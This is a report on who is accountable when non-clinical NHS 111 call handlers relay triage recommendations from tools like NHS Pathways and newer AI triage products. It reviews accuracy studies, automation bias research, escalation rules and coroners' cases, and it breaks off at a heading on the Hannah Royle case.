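# Accountability for frontline staff who relay AI recommendations to patients or customers

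## What does it mean to relay an automated recommendation, and who is involved?

In many health services, the person who answers the phone has no clinical training and works from software recommendations. The call handler asks questions, enters the answers and passes on the result, such as advice to go to A&E, talk to a pharmacist or see a doctor within a day. Relaying a recommendation means passing it to a member of the public in this way, word for word or paraphrased. The software is a decision-support tool, which turns answers or data about a case into a recommendation. The call handler is a frontline worker, an employee who deals directly with the public and has no specialist training in the matter at hand.

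If the advice is wrong and someone is harmed, the worker who relayed it, the employer, the supervising clinician or the toolmaker could be responsible. This is hard to settle because the worker hears the caller but cannot judge the advice, while the people who wrote it could judge it but never hear the caller.

Most of the evidence comes from NHS 111, the telephone line that people in England ring for urgent health problems. Its tool, NHS Pathways, follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so what researchers and coroners have found may not all apply to newer AI products.

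### An ordinary call

Suppose a man rings NHS 111 on a Saturday afternoon because he has been vomiting since breakfast. A health advisor, the non-clinical call handler who takes 111 calls, enters his details in the call centre's own software and opens NHS Pathways inside it. The advisor then begins triage, the sorting of people by how urgently they need care and where they should get it.

The first questions are about emergencies. NHS Digital's *How it works*, a public guide to the system, calls this stage Module 0. It covers consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and well-known conditions that callers often name themselves, often correctly, such as a heart attack or a stroke. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questions.

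The man gets through Module 0. In Module 1 a picture of a body appears on the screen, matched to the patient's age and sex, and the advisor picks a pathway according to the main or worst symptom. If the caller cannot single one out, the advisor should ask a clinician. Each answer determines the next question, and the questions run from the most dangerous possibilities to the mildest. NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a letter from the maker to a London coroner, sets out the route for vomiting. Early questions check for unconsciousness, signs of shock and severe breathlessness, any of which would lead to an ambulance. The next questions cover confusion, vomiting blood and repeated vomiting. Another covers surgery in the past seven days, but some callers never hear it because an earlier answer has ended the questioning.

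The questioning ends when an answer points to something that the system cannot safely exclude (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*). That answer determines the outcome of triage, called the disposition, which consists of a type of care and a time limit. For the man with the vomiting, the disposition might be to speak to a clinician in a local service within two hours. The advisor tells him this and the call ends.

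A disposition tells the caller what care to seek and how soon, but not what is wrong with him. In this case it means that, based on his answers, the system could rule out the causes that need an ambulance but not everything that needs a clinician this afternoon. If it advises him that he can wait, it has ruled out more causes. Such advice is common. Pilbery and colleagues studied 56,102 calls made in 2021 by patients in and around Bradford, all of which ended in a referral to primary care (GPs and similar local services). In 13,080 of them, nearly a quarter, the time limit was longer than six hours.

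NHS England expects health advisors to probe, which means asking follow-up questions until an answer is clear enough to enter. If a caller responds to a question about confusion by saying he feels "a bit funny", the advisor has to work out whether to record a yes or a no. The advisor also chooses the pathway at the start. So a faithfully relayed disposition can still be wrong for the caller if the advisor chose the pathway poorly or recorded an answer badly.

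### The people and bodies in the chain

Several parties help determine what an NHS 111 caller is told. The table shows what each of them knows and controls.

| Party | Knows | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The symptoms, the medical history, any advice from a hospital | What to mention, and whether to follow the advice |
| Health advisor | What the caller says, and the questions on the screen | Choice of pathway, probing, the answers entered, the decision to involve a clinician |
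| Clinical advisor (the nurse, paramedic or other clinician to whom a health advisor can pass a call) | Medicine, but only the calls that reach them | The outcome of any call they take over or check |
| Deploying organisation (the body that gives the tool to its staff) | Its own staffing, and its audits of calls | Hiring, training sessions, the number of clinicians on shift |
| Maker | The full logic of the tool, and cases that services report to it | Questions, dispositions, training materials, the terms of the licence |
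| Regulator | What makers must show about their products | The rules for medical devices |

NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, the official instructions for use, lists the Department of Health and Social Care as owner and NHS England, a public body, as manufacturer. Class 1 is the lowest risk class for medical devices. The deploying organisations, which include ambulance services, sign a licence with conditions on training and operation. One condition is that clinical help must be available to health advisors during live calls, at all hours. Separate IT companies supply the software in which NHS Pathways runs, under a licence of their own. An independent group hosted by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges oversees the safety of the dispositions. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the regulator. The AI and Digital Regulations Service,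 a guidance site for health and care, lists as legally required the MHRA's guidance on whether a technology counts as a medical device.

Clinical advisors are formally part of the process, but Pilbery and colleagues found one involved in only about 17.5% of the calls they studied. The true share may be higher, since the data don't show when a clinician gives a health advisor a quick answer without taking over the call. In the instructions for use, NHS Digital expects clinicians to apply their own knowledge and not to rely solely on the tool's output. It sets no such expectation for health advisors, who have no clinical knowledge to apply.

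In the coroner's case, London Ambulance Service had seen where the pathways might fall short but could not change them. Muluembet Yohanes, whose calls for help followed neurosurgery, died in February 2025. The ambulance service told the coroner that it had recommended adding neurosurgery to the supporting information for the head injury and vomiting pathways. NHS England declined, saying that the tool works from symptoms, that nobody could write a question for every possible operation, and that a separate route already exists for patients who leave hospital with specific instructions. It undertook to review the training for that route instead. NHS England's reasons are respectable, and a question for every procedure would slow the tool down when speed matters. But the decision lay with the tool's maker, and the health advisors who take such calls have no say in it.

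### Rules and learning

People write every step of a rule-based tool in advance. Clinicians on the NHS Pathways team, all nurses, paramedics or doctors, decide which question follows each answer and which disposition each branch leads to. The same answers always produce the same disposition. The tool changes when its authors update it, typically every 12 weeks, and staff must train on each new release. If a disposition looks wrong, an investigator can trace it back through the branches to the rule that produced it and ask its authors why they wrote it that way.

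Developers build a learning tool by adjusting a statistical model until its outputs resemble the decisions clinicians made in a large number of past cases, without writing the individual steps. The *AI Triage Accuracy Protocol* (2025), a University of Manchester research plan, aims to find out whether AI models can replicate clinicians' triage decisions. The researchers also plan to test whether a model's performance holds up in other regions and over time. These tests matter more for a learning tool than for a decision tree, because a model fitted to one population's cases may do worse on another's.

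Some machine-learning tools stay fixed after release, while others keep changing. The software company OneAdvanced says its model can incorporate GPs' corrections over time, TelcoNews UK reported. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an evaluation in the NHS, describes AI-enabled triage as typically combining machine learning with rule-based clinical logic. It classes NHS 111 as deterministic, meaning that the system follows fixed rules.

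Frontline workers may not be able to tell whether a recommendation on their screen came from a decision tree or a trained model, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who later asks why it was wrong. An investigator may be able to trace a decision tree's error to a particular rule and the people who approved it. With a trained model, the most precise explanation may be that the training data included too few similar patients, and the inquiry then has to turn to those who chose the data, tested the model and decided to use it.

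### Where the tools are in use in 2026

NHS Pathways has been in use since 2005. Every NHS 111 service and more than half of England's 999 telephone services use it, and NHS England reports that it supports over 2.5 million assessments a month by phone, online and in person.

Scotland has its own 111 line, which a separate body, NHS 24, runs with a different tool. ITPro, a technology news site, puts its volume at around two million urgent care calls a year and describes its new clinical reasoning engine as "an AI-powered support system". NHS 24 bought the engine from Elsevier under a contract worth £4.5 million over up to five years. The purchase notice, *NHS24 Clinical Reasoning Engine* (2024), describes it as a replacement for Arezzo, an ageing Elsevier product that managed "clinical protocols", and required it to work with NHS 24's existing "decision tree processes". The notice does not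 use the term AI, and neither does NHS 24's (2025) announcement that its new systems had gone live that October.

That evidence suggests the Scottish engine is a rule-based tool and the press label is misleading, but it is not conclusive, because neither document describes how the software works internally. Elsevier and NHS 24 also share the maker's role in Scotland. Elsevier supplies the engine, but NHS 24, which deploys it, claims intellectual property in the decision trees that run on it, so a fault in a Scottish disposition could lie in NHS 24's own content.

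The clearest NHS example of AI in triage is a tool in the NHS App, which Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls "My NHS GP". NHS England piloted it at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, patients answer questions that adapt to their replies, and may have to send photos. The tool produces a summary, a clinician reviews it, and the practice contacts the patient by phone or text message. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* sets out a plan to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028.

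NHS England credits the pilot with a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone. Trust the Evidence's *TTE seeks further regulatory review of NHS England's AI announcement*, written by critics of the claim, argues that the data NHS England released in September 2026 do not reproduce this figure, and that the practice changed several things at once. Even if the figure is correct, it measures phone queues, not whether patients got the right advice.

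Researchers at the University of Oxford are running a trial at the same practice until August 2027. It combines Visiba Triage, a commercial tool, with information from patients' medical records. Digital Marketplace's *VISIBA UK LIMITED*, the company's supplier listing on a government purchasing site, describes the tool as a Class IIa medical device (one step above NHS Pathways) trained on thousands of real cases. The summary goes to doctors, paramedics, pharmacists or nurses. A trained receptionist will operate the system for patients who cannot use the app, so a frontline worker may enter the answers even when a clinician makes the decision.

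### Who speaks to the patient

These services differ in who, if anyone, stands between the tool and the patient. On the NHS 111 and NHS 24 phone lines, a frontline worker relays the output, usually with no clinician involved in the call. In the Sussex pilot, according to HTN, a clinician reviews the case before the patient hears anything. Elsewhere, the software deals with the patient directly. This report covers only the first two arrangements, because only they include a person who could notice that something is wrong.

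The same tool can fall under more than one of these arrangements. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* lists NHS 111 Online, where people answer the questions themselves without a health advisor, among the services that use NHS Pathways. The NHS App tool is harder to place. NHS England says it either directs patients to a suitable service or gives clinicians the information to prioritise them. James Murray, health secretary when the rollout was announced, told LBC in *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app* that some people might do better to go to a pharmacy. If the software sends them there without a clinician looking at the case, those patients are in the direct arrangement, even if clinicians review other cases. That would be hard to reconcile with Shaw and colleagues' statement in May 2026 that final decisions in AI-enabled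 triage remain subject to human review.

When an AI receptionist deals with patients directly, no staff member is on the call to notice that it has failed to understand them. Digital Trends reported the case of Judith Butterfield, a 71-year-old in South Yorkshire whose speech was fragmented after a stroke. Her GP surgery used EMMA, an automated phone receptionist from QuantumLoopAI, which repeatedly failed to understand her when she tried to book an appointment. A human receptionist with no clinical training would probably have recognised the problem within a sentence or two. Butterfield moved to another practice, and the surgery has since withdrawn the system. The company says callers can ask for a human at any time, but that option is of limited use to a caller the system cannot understand.

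### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, and arguments about AI advice go wrong when they do. Responsibility means having the task, accountability means having to answer for how it went, and liability means having to pay or be punished.

In the call about vomiting, the health advisor is responsible for choosing the pathway, probing and relaying the disposition accurately. The deploying organisation is responsible for having a clinician within reach, and the maker for putting the right questions in the right order. An advisor who does the job perfectly may still have to account for the call, to a manager at the monthly audit or to a coroner at an inquest. The maker can be held to account too. NHS England had to explain its design in its letter, which replied to a prevention of future deaths report,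 a coroner's formal warning that a risk revealed by an inquest may cause more deaths. It did not have to pay compensation, because a coroner cannot award it.

Under vicarious liability, an employer that did nothing wrong itself must still pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them well. In other cases, nobody is liable for a patient's harm. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that a particular person or body failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm, and a bad outcome after a correctly handled call is not enough to show either.

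## How often is the relayed advice right, and would staff notice if it were wrong?

Nobody keeps a list of the NHS 111 calls that ended in wrong advice. Researchers estimate the number by linking call records to hospital and death records to see what happened to each patient over the next day, two days or month. The advice looks wrong if a patient told to stay at home is in intensive care a week later. It looks too cautious if a patient goes to A&E as advised and needs no treatment.

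Getting worse or going to A&E after a call does not prove that the advice was wrong. Some patients get worse after a call that everyone handled well, and some go to A&E because they are frightened or cannot get a GP appointment. The researchers measure how often later events did not match the advice, which is only a rough guide to how often the advice was wrong.

Two measures recur in these studies. Sensitivity is the share of patients who turned out to need urgent care whom triage marked as urgent, so low sensitivity means that dangerous cases are missed. Specificity is the share of patients who turned out not to need urgent care whom triage marked as less urgent, so low specificity means that too many people go to hospital unnecessarily. Neither figure means much alone, because a service that sent every caller to A&E would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero.

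All the accuracy studies here concern NHS 111, so they measure triage with a fixed-rule tool.

### Health advisors compared with clinicians

About half of NHS 111 calls go on to a second triage. The health advisor passes the case to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the patient back and assesses them again, so researchers have two ratings of the same patient. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) covers 98,946 such calls from three providers in the north-west, made between April 2019 and October 2020. Health advisors gave the first rating using NHS Pathways, and 253 clinicians gave the second using a different program, Odyssey. The researchers then checked which patients went to A&E or were admitted to hospital in the 24 hours after the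 second triage.

| | Health advisors | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 (71%) | 19,984 (20%) |
| Share of those patients who went to A&E | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of those patients who became inpatients | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Share of all A&E attenders rated beforehand as needing care within six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Patients in A&E's two most urgent categories rated beforehand as able to wait longer than six hours | 159 of 3,003 (5.3%) | 493 of 3,003 (16.4%) |

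Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians triage more accurately than health advisors, and clinicians clearly do overstate urgency less often. Health advisors marked seven in ten calls as needing care within two hours, and most of those patients did not go to hospital. Some may still have needed a GP that quickly, so not every urgent rating was necessarily wrong.

The health advisors missed fewer serious cases than the clinicians, who rated three times as many of the sickest patients as able to wait. This probably has little to do with skill, because the advisors marked 71% of calls as urgent, and anyone who does that will catch most of the serious ones.

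The sample makes both groups look better, in different ways. It includes only calls that NHS 111 had already passed on as urgent, so it leaves out callers whom health advisors sent straight to hospital and those they sent to a pharmacy, including any who collapsed that night. The 5.3% figure is therefore not the rate at which health advisors miss danger across all their calls. The clinicians spoke to patients last, and some patients went to A&E because a clinician had just told them to, which makes the clinicians' urgent ratings look more accurate. Inpatient admission depends less on what a nurse said on the phone, and by that measure too the clinicians' urgent ratings were right about twice as often.

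Clinicians also differed a great deal from one another. Sexton and colleagues looked at patients who were admitted to hospital within a day of a clinician rating them as able to wait, about 1.5% of all the calls. The odds of this were about 16 times higher with clinicians near one end of the range than with those near the other. The odds were also higher for calls shorter than five minutes and for calls between midnight and 6am. Clinicians are therefore a loose standard for judging health advisors, since a patient's chances depended heavily on which clinician rang back.

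Calls about children show a wider gap. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, analysed 972,221 calls about under-16s in Yorkshire and the Humber between February 2014 and March 2017. Health advisors handled 73.5% of them alone, and a clinical advisor took part in the rest. Advice to care for the child at home was the outcome of 31% of calls involving a clinical advisor and 0.9% of the others. The paper describes clinical advisors as 45 times as likely to give this advice, but 45 is a ratio of odds, which is higher than the ratio of probabilities when the advice is common in one of the groups. The percentages differ by a factor of about 33.

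The clinical advisors' reassurance seems to have been sound. Parents who heard it were less likely to take their child to A&E anyway. When they did go, hospitals were not clearly more likely to admit the child, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase. Fewer of the children were admitted to hospital by another route in the following week.

But the two groups did not take a random share of the calls. In the call centres that Turnbull, Pope and colleagues (2014) observed for an earlier study, *The work, workforce, technology and organisational implications of the '111' single point*, health advisors transferred calls that were heading for self-care to a clinical advisor, who then gave the advice. If the Yorkshire centres worked the same way, much of the difference between 0.9% and 31% reflects who was allowed to close such calls, and is weak evidence of who judged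 them better.

### Adults who went to hospital anyway

*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021), a larger study of adults by the same Sheffield group, covers 3.6 million calls in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2013 to 2017. In about three-quarters of the calls, the advice was self-care or a visit to a GP, pharmacist or other local service. Of those 2.77 million callers, 289,748 (10.5%) went to A&E within 48 hours, and hospitals admitted 106,207 of them.

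Those 106,207 admissions amount to 3.8% of everyone who received the advice, but they shouldn't all be counted as cases where the advice was wrong. The group includes people advised to see a GP within an hour or two, which is hardly advice to wait. It also counts callers who hung up before hearing any recommendation as having received self-care advice. Half of the self-care group who went to A&E were there within about an hour of the call, so many of them probably never accepted the advice, or never got any. On the other hand, the count leaves out anyone who deteriorated after the second day.

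Hospitals admitted 36.7% of the people who went to A&E despite advice to use a GP or stay at home. That was more than twice the 15.8% admitted among those NHS 111 had told to make their own way to A&E, though below the 50.9% among those who arrived after it sent an ambulance. Callers who ignore reassurance are a selected group, and presumably many did so because they felt very ill. That suggests some callers knew something about their condition that the questions had not drawn out, or that the health advisor had not managed to enter. Among people who went to A&E after self-care advice, hospitals admitted nearly 60% of the over-75s, compared with just over 20% of those aged 16 to 44.

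### A worked example from 2020

The first wave of COVID-19 allows a clearer calculation because the outcome was so serious. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire with suspected COVID-19 between 18 March and 29 June 2020. They defined a bad outcome as death or the need for organ support, such as a ventilator, within 30 days of the first call. They rounded their counts to the nearest five, so the totals are very slightly off.

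| Advice at the first call | Died or needed organ support | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance or urgent assessment | 890 | 15,035 | 15,925 |
| Self-care or non-urgent assessment | 310 | 24,025 | 24,335 |
| Total | 1,200 | 39,060 | 40,260 |

Triage marked 890 of the 1,200 people who had a bad outcome as urgent, a sensitivity of 74%, so it missed about a quarter of them. It marked 24,025 of the 39,060 people who avoided a bad outcome as non-urgent, a specificity of about 62%.

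A health advisor deals with the people in the second row one caller at a time, so neither percentage describes the work as she experiences it. Of the 24,335 people in that row, 310 (1.3%, or about one in 78) went on to die or need organ support. The risk was lower for those told to look after themselves (85 of 12,925, or one in 152) and higher for those told to expect a further, non-urgent COVID-19 assessment (215 of 10,510, or one in 49).

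Suppose she gives low-urgency advice to 20 such callers on every shift. On average, one patient from every four shifts will die or need organ support within the month, or about 25 patients over 100 shifts. She would soon notice these outcomes if she could see them, but the call ends and the patient's next contact is usually with somebody else. The delay also makes the outcomes harder to connect to her advice. Only 320 of the 1,200 bad outcomes came within 72 hours of the first call, and 530 came more than a week after it.

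She does not learn about the other 77 callers either. If she hears back only through a complaint or a coroner's letter, she cannot tell whether that case was one failure in 50 calls or one in 5,000.

Not all of the 310 were mistakes. Someone with a mild cough on day two may have had no sign that they would be seriously ill by day nine, and a perfect triage system would still have told some of them to stay at home. The figures also combine health advisors and clinicians. But later calls identified few of the missed patients. When Marincowitz and colleagues repeated the calculation using the last call before the patient died or needed organ support, sensitivity rose only from 74% to 77%.

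They also found that triage was underusing repeat calls as a warning sign. Among patients with a bad outcome, those who had contacted NHS 111 three or more times had about four times the odds of having received low-urgency advice at the first call, compared with those who had called once. The researchers reported this to the ambulance service that ran the line. Staff can interpret repeat calls differently. At one call centre in 2011–2012, Turnbull and colleagues watched a clinical advisor deal with a woman who had already made three calls that day and had seen an ambulance crew. The advice was to put her through as a case for a doctor, because "we can't keep sending crews". That may have been right for her, but staff who reason this way would miss the pattern in the COVID-19 data.

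Figures from London show that few patients given self-care advice call NHS 111 back. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, traced what people did after a first call about a complaint. Of 257,949 cases that ended in self-care advice, the patient's next recorded contact was with NHS 111 again in only 4%, with A&E in 5% and with an out-of-hours GP in 7%. Those who rang NHS 111 again would not necessarily have reached the same person. In 83% there was no further contact on record, but the records did not include daytime GP surgeries, so it is unclear how many of these patients recovered and how many saw their own GP. The advice was missing for two-thirds of all the cases in the study, which limits how far the percentages can be trusted.

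Health advisors know about this gap. One told Turnbull and colleagues that she had advised a man to call his own GP and hoped he wouldn't leave it until the next day. "I wish there was a way for me to check," she said.

### What health advisors do when a recommendation feels wrong

A health advisor who doesn't know the outcome of a call can still have a feeling about it. The best evidence on what advisors do with that feeling comes from *Risk work in NHS 111* (Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues, 2017), which describes how they manage risk. It draws on 356 hours of observation at five NHS 111 sites in 2011 and 2012, and on six focus groups with 47 people. The paper concludes that health advisors do far more than read out questions. They interpret, use judgement and treat the tool flexibly, and they pass some of the risk to clinicians and callers.

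Advisors first have to interpret the caller's words. The 2014 report on the same sites quotes a health advisor on the question of whether a child is "floppy and lifeless". A worried parent may say yes about a child who is only sleepy, and a yes means an ambulance is sent. So the advisor keeps the parent talking and asks whether the child is like a ragdoll. Another advisor explained that everyone says yes to a question about "ripping or tearing" pain until you learn how to phrase it. New staff often send a lot of ambulances, partly because they have not yet learned to ask questions this way.

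Advisors can also word their questions to get the answer they already expect. "You can ask them in such a way as to change the response," one said. Health advisors could not lower the urgency of a disposition, but some repeated a question or restarted the triage when a call was heading for an ambulance they thought unnecessary. Some did the same to make sure an ambulance was sent. In either case the record would show an ordinary triage, so an investigator could not easily tell that the advisor's instinct had steered the tool.

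More often, staff who doubted the advice passed the call to a clinician. At one site, a health advisor had followed the eye pathway for a patient whose mother suspected hay fever, and the recommendation on screen was to see an optician within three days. It "didn't quite feel right", so she passed the call to the paramedic on the clinical desk. At another site, staff disliked the instruction to see a GP within three days so much that several admitted in a focus group to routinely sending those callers to a nurse, which their manager had not known. These staff had previously worked for an out-of-hours GP service where nearly every caller spoke to a doctor, and they felt the new advice was a worse service.

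Health advisors also handed some of the decision to the caller. They repeated symptoms back for confirmation, which checked the facts but also made the caller responsible for them. An advisor who suspected that an ambulance was unnecessary might ask what the caller would like to do, but she pressed harder if she thought it was needed. Two of the sites discouraged sharing the decision and trained staff to trust the disposition, present it as the only option and avoid sounding hesitant.

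Staff do notice recommendations that seem odd to them, but it is less certain that they notice the wrong ones. They judged what was odd from their experience of calls, and they rarely found out how the calls ended. Staff at every site also believed that NHS Pathways was too cautious, and much of what they did to work around it was meant to avoid sending ambulances. The accuracy studies suggest that they were right on average. But a worker who has learned that the tool overstates urgency may start to discount real warnings. She may also trust it too much when it advises waiting, reasoning that advice from such a cautious system must be safe. The staff who upgraded the three-day advice did not do this, so the second worry is only a possibility.

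In a staff survey at the five sites, 70% of non-clinical staff and 27% of clinicians agreed that non-clinical call handlers could safely assess calls with NHS Pathways. Fewer than half of the staff who received the survey replied, and each group had a stake in the answer.

A clinician can correct a wrong disposition only if the call reaches one. Pope, Turnbull and colleagues (2017), in *Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success?*, found that health advisors transferred about 20% of answered calls to a clinical advisor between 2014 and 2016. Neither this figure nor the 17.5% that Pilbery and colleagues found around Bradford includes quick informal help. Still, in most calls the only check was the health advisor's own sense that something was wrong.

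### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. It can lead a person to act on a bad recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The second error is the more dangerous one for a health advisor. A caller may sound very ill even though every answer they give leads towards a GP appointment the next day. The only evidence against that recommendation is what the advisor can hear, and she may not know how much weight to give it.

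Most experiments on this have tested clinicians using tools that learn from data, so their results apply only indirectly to other staff and tools. The setting closest to NHS 111 is Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre, where Blomberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2021 as *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. A model trained on past calls analysed live calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. For about half of these, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw an alert. In the 654 flagged calls where the patient was in cardiac arrest, dispatchers recognised it 93.1% of the time with the alert and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

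That result is nearly the reverse of automation bias. The dispatchers, who had medical training, did not defer to the machine, and the alerts changed little. They had some reason to be sceptical, since only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed cardiac arrest. Health advisors are in a similar position when NHS Pathways produces ambulance dispositions that they have learned to doubt.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 paper by Jabbour and colleagues, clearly shows clinicians deferring to a faulty model. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, along with chest X-rays, and asked for the cause. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With predictions from a deliberately biased model, they were right about 62% of the time, even though they could see the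 X-rays and knew enough to disagree. One version of the model leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had driven the prediction did not restore their accuracy, even when the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the illness.

Training in AI does not seem to stop staff from being misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half of them saw chatbot advice with errors planted in some of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose chatbot advice had no planted errors.

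In the 2025 paper *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues gave 300 people without medical training answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from a language model. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated inaccurate AI answers as trustworthy and said they would be willing to follow them.

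Bean and colleagues tested a task closer to triage in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK a medical scenario and asked what was wrong and what care to seek, from an ambulance down to self-care. When the language models were given the scenarios directly, they chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average. People who consulted the same models chose it less than 45% of the time, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. One reason was that participants left out important details when they described the problem to the models. Health advisors ask questions to draw out such details, so a trained advisor might do better with such a tool than a member of the public alone.

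None of these experiments tested a call handler relaying a disposition to a caller, and the NHS 111 studies are based on observation and records. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2024) reviews 62 studies of such calls, nearly half from Sweden. It lists decision-support tools among the things that shape a conversation, but most of its material comes from interviews, surveys and recordings. Those methods can reveal an operator's unease about a recommendation, but they cannot measure how often operators pass on a wrong one without feeling uneasy.

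A direct test would not be hard to design. NHS Pathways has a training version, which Turnbull and colleagues saw running on laptops in one of the call centres. Actors could ring health advisors with scripted symptoms, and for some calls researchers could alter the software to give advice a clinician would reject. They could then measure how often advisors relayed the altered advice, how often they took it to a clinician, and how long they hesitated before doing either. The altered advice would need to include both needless ambulances and false reassurance, because an advisor who queries the first may still relay the second.

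## When must the worker hand a case to a qualified professional?

Escalation means handing a case, or a question about it, to a qualified professional. A health advisor can escalate to a clinician when she doubts a recommendation, and on some calls she must. On NHS 111, this duty comes from the licence that each deploying organisation signs and from the training that the system's maker writes. Laws that reserve some tasks for licensed staff separately limit what she may do.

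The best evidence on how these rules work comes from inquests, where a coroner can compare what staff did on a call with what the tool's maker thinks they should have done. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* identifies 11 prevention of future deaths reports since 2015 that raised safety concerns about NHS Pathways. That count doesn't measure how often the rules fail, because coroners investigate only deaths, and not all of them. All the tools in the cases below follow fixed rules.

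### Training, clinicians and complex calls

Health advisors must finish training and pass assessments before they take live calls, and they have more assessments afterwards, according to NHS Digital's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)*. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* puts the licence requirement at 10 weeks of learning, supervised practice and consolidated practice. Practice Plus Group (2025), which runs NHS 111 services, offers a six-week NHS Pathways course with two written assessments and a set of role-played calls, and trainees can resit once. The six weeks probably leave out some of the supervised practice that the government counts.

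The licence also defines the clinicians who take over cases as registered nurses, registered paramedics or people with another recognised clinical qualification. NHS Digital (2021), which then managed the tool, quoted this definition to a coroner, along with the deploying organisation's duty to ensure that each clinician can assess patients independently, weigh up possible diagnoses and refer or discharge people. In its letter about Muluembet Yohanes, NHS England described the constant availability of these clinicians as "a core system control".

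A health advisor's duty to involve a qualified professional depends mainly on whether the call is "complex". *Inquest into the death of Jennifer Mary Withey* (Worwood, 2019), a letter from the deputy clinical director of NHS Pathways to a coroner in Cornwall, defines a complex call as one that isn't straightforward and in which the advisor judges that she is at or beyond the limits of her knowledge. Four kinds of call always count as complex. In July 2026 NHS England gave another coroner a similar list, which included a trigger based on the number of "not sure" answers. The table sets out the triggers from both letters and what the advisor has to work out for each.

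| Trigger | What the health advisor has to judge |
|---|---|
| Three "not sure" answers | Nothing, beyond keeping count |
| A question about medication or a medical procedure | Whether the caller is asking one |
| Several symptoms, and the caller can't pick the main one | Whether any of them threatens the airway, breathing or circulation, in which case the questions continue |
| Too little information | Whether more probing would help |
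| A medical history, or medical terms | Whether they complicate the call |
| Anything else she finds too difficult | Whether she has reached her limit |

Trainers sum up the process as "If in doubt, shout". The advisor can ask a clinician for help during the call or choose Early Exit, which ends the questions and transfers the caller to a clinician. Callers who refuse a disposition also go to a clinician through Early Exit, although NHS Pathways does not class their calls as complex.

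### What the rules leave to the worker

Only the count of "not sure" answers is close to automatic. Every other trigger depends on the advisor noticing something, and the last one depends on how confident she feels. Worwood argued that this was deliberate, because people find different calls difficult and a fixed list might encourage staff to struggle on with a hard call that was "not on the list". This is a good argument for a broad rule, which also makes it easier for nervous staff to ask for help. But the rule doesn't help a caller whose advisor feels no doubt, and an advisor with ten weeks of training may not know enough to recognise when she should have doubts.

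Sebastian Hibberd, aged six, died after his bowel folded in on itself. He got steadily worse over a weekend, and on the Monday his father sought advice from NHS 111 and the GP surgery, but nobody recognised that the boy's life was in danger. According to the summary by Patient Safety Learning (2019), the coroner warned that without changes NHS Pathways would not give call handlers enough help to recognise an acutely unwell child. Telling staff to ask for help when in doubt would not have addressed that concern.

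The trigger for medical history has a different weakness, since it usually depends on the caller volunteering the history and the advisor recognising that it matters. NHS Pathways does not routinely prompt the advisor to ask about past illnesses, because the question could delay the search for life-threatening symptoms and a non-clinical worker could not safely interpret the reply. Questions about history appear only where they bear on a symptom, such as a question about heart conditions in the chest pain pathway. NHS England (2024) also responded to a coroner's concern that health advisors cannot see a patient's GP summary.

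South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Hannah Royle deceased* (2021), a letter to the coroner in a case discussed below, described NHS Pathways as a tool for triaging a symptom in an otherwise well patient with no medical history and no medication issues. Staff clearly do not apply this description literally, because it would send most older callers to a clinician, and most calls never reach one.

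NHS Digital has also given coroners two accounts of the health advisor's role that are hard to reconcile. In *Inquest into the death of Shanté Andreé Marie Turay-Thomas* (2020), it argued that requiring call handlers to use their own judgement or "act unprompted by the system" would be unsafe. The passage was about advice on adrenaline injectors, so it does not strictly contradict the complex call process. An advisor can leave medical advice to the tool and still decide for herself when to fetch a nurse. But she usually makes that decision unprompted, and she needs some of the clinical knowledge that the role does not require to make it well.

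### Hannah Royle: a missed escalation, then a poor one

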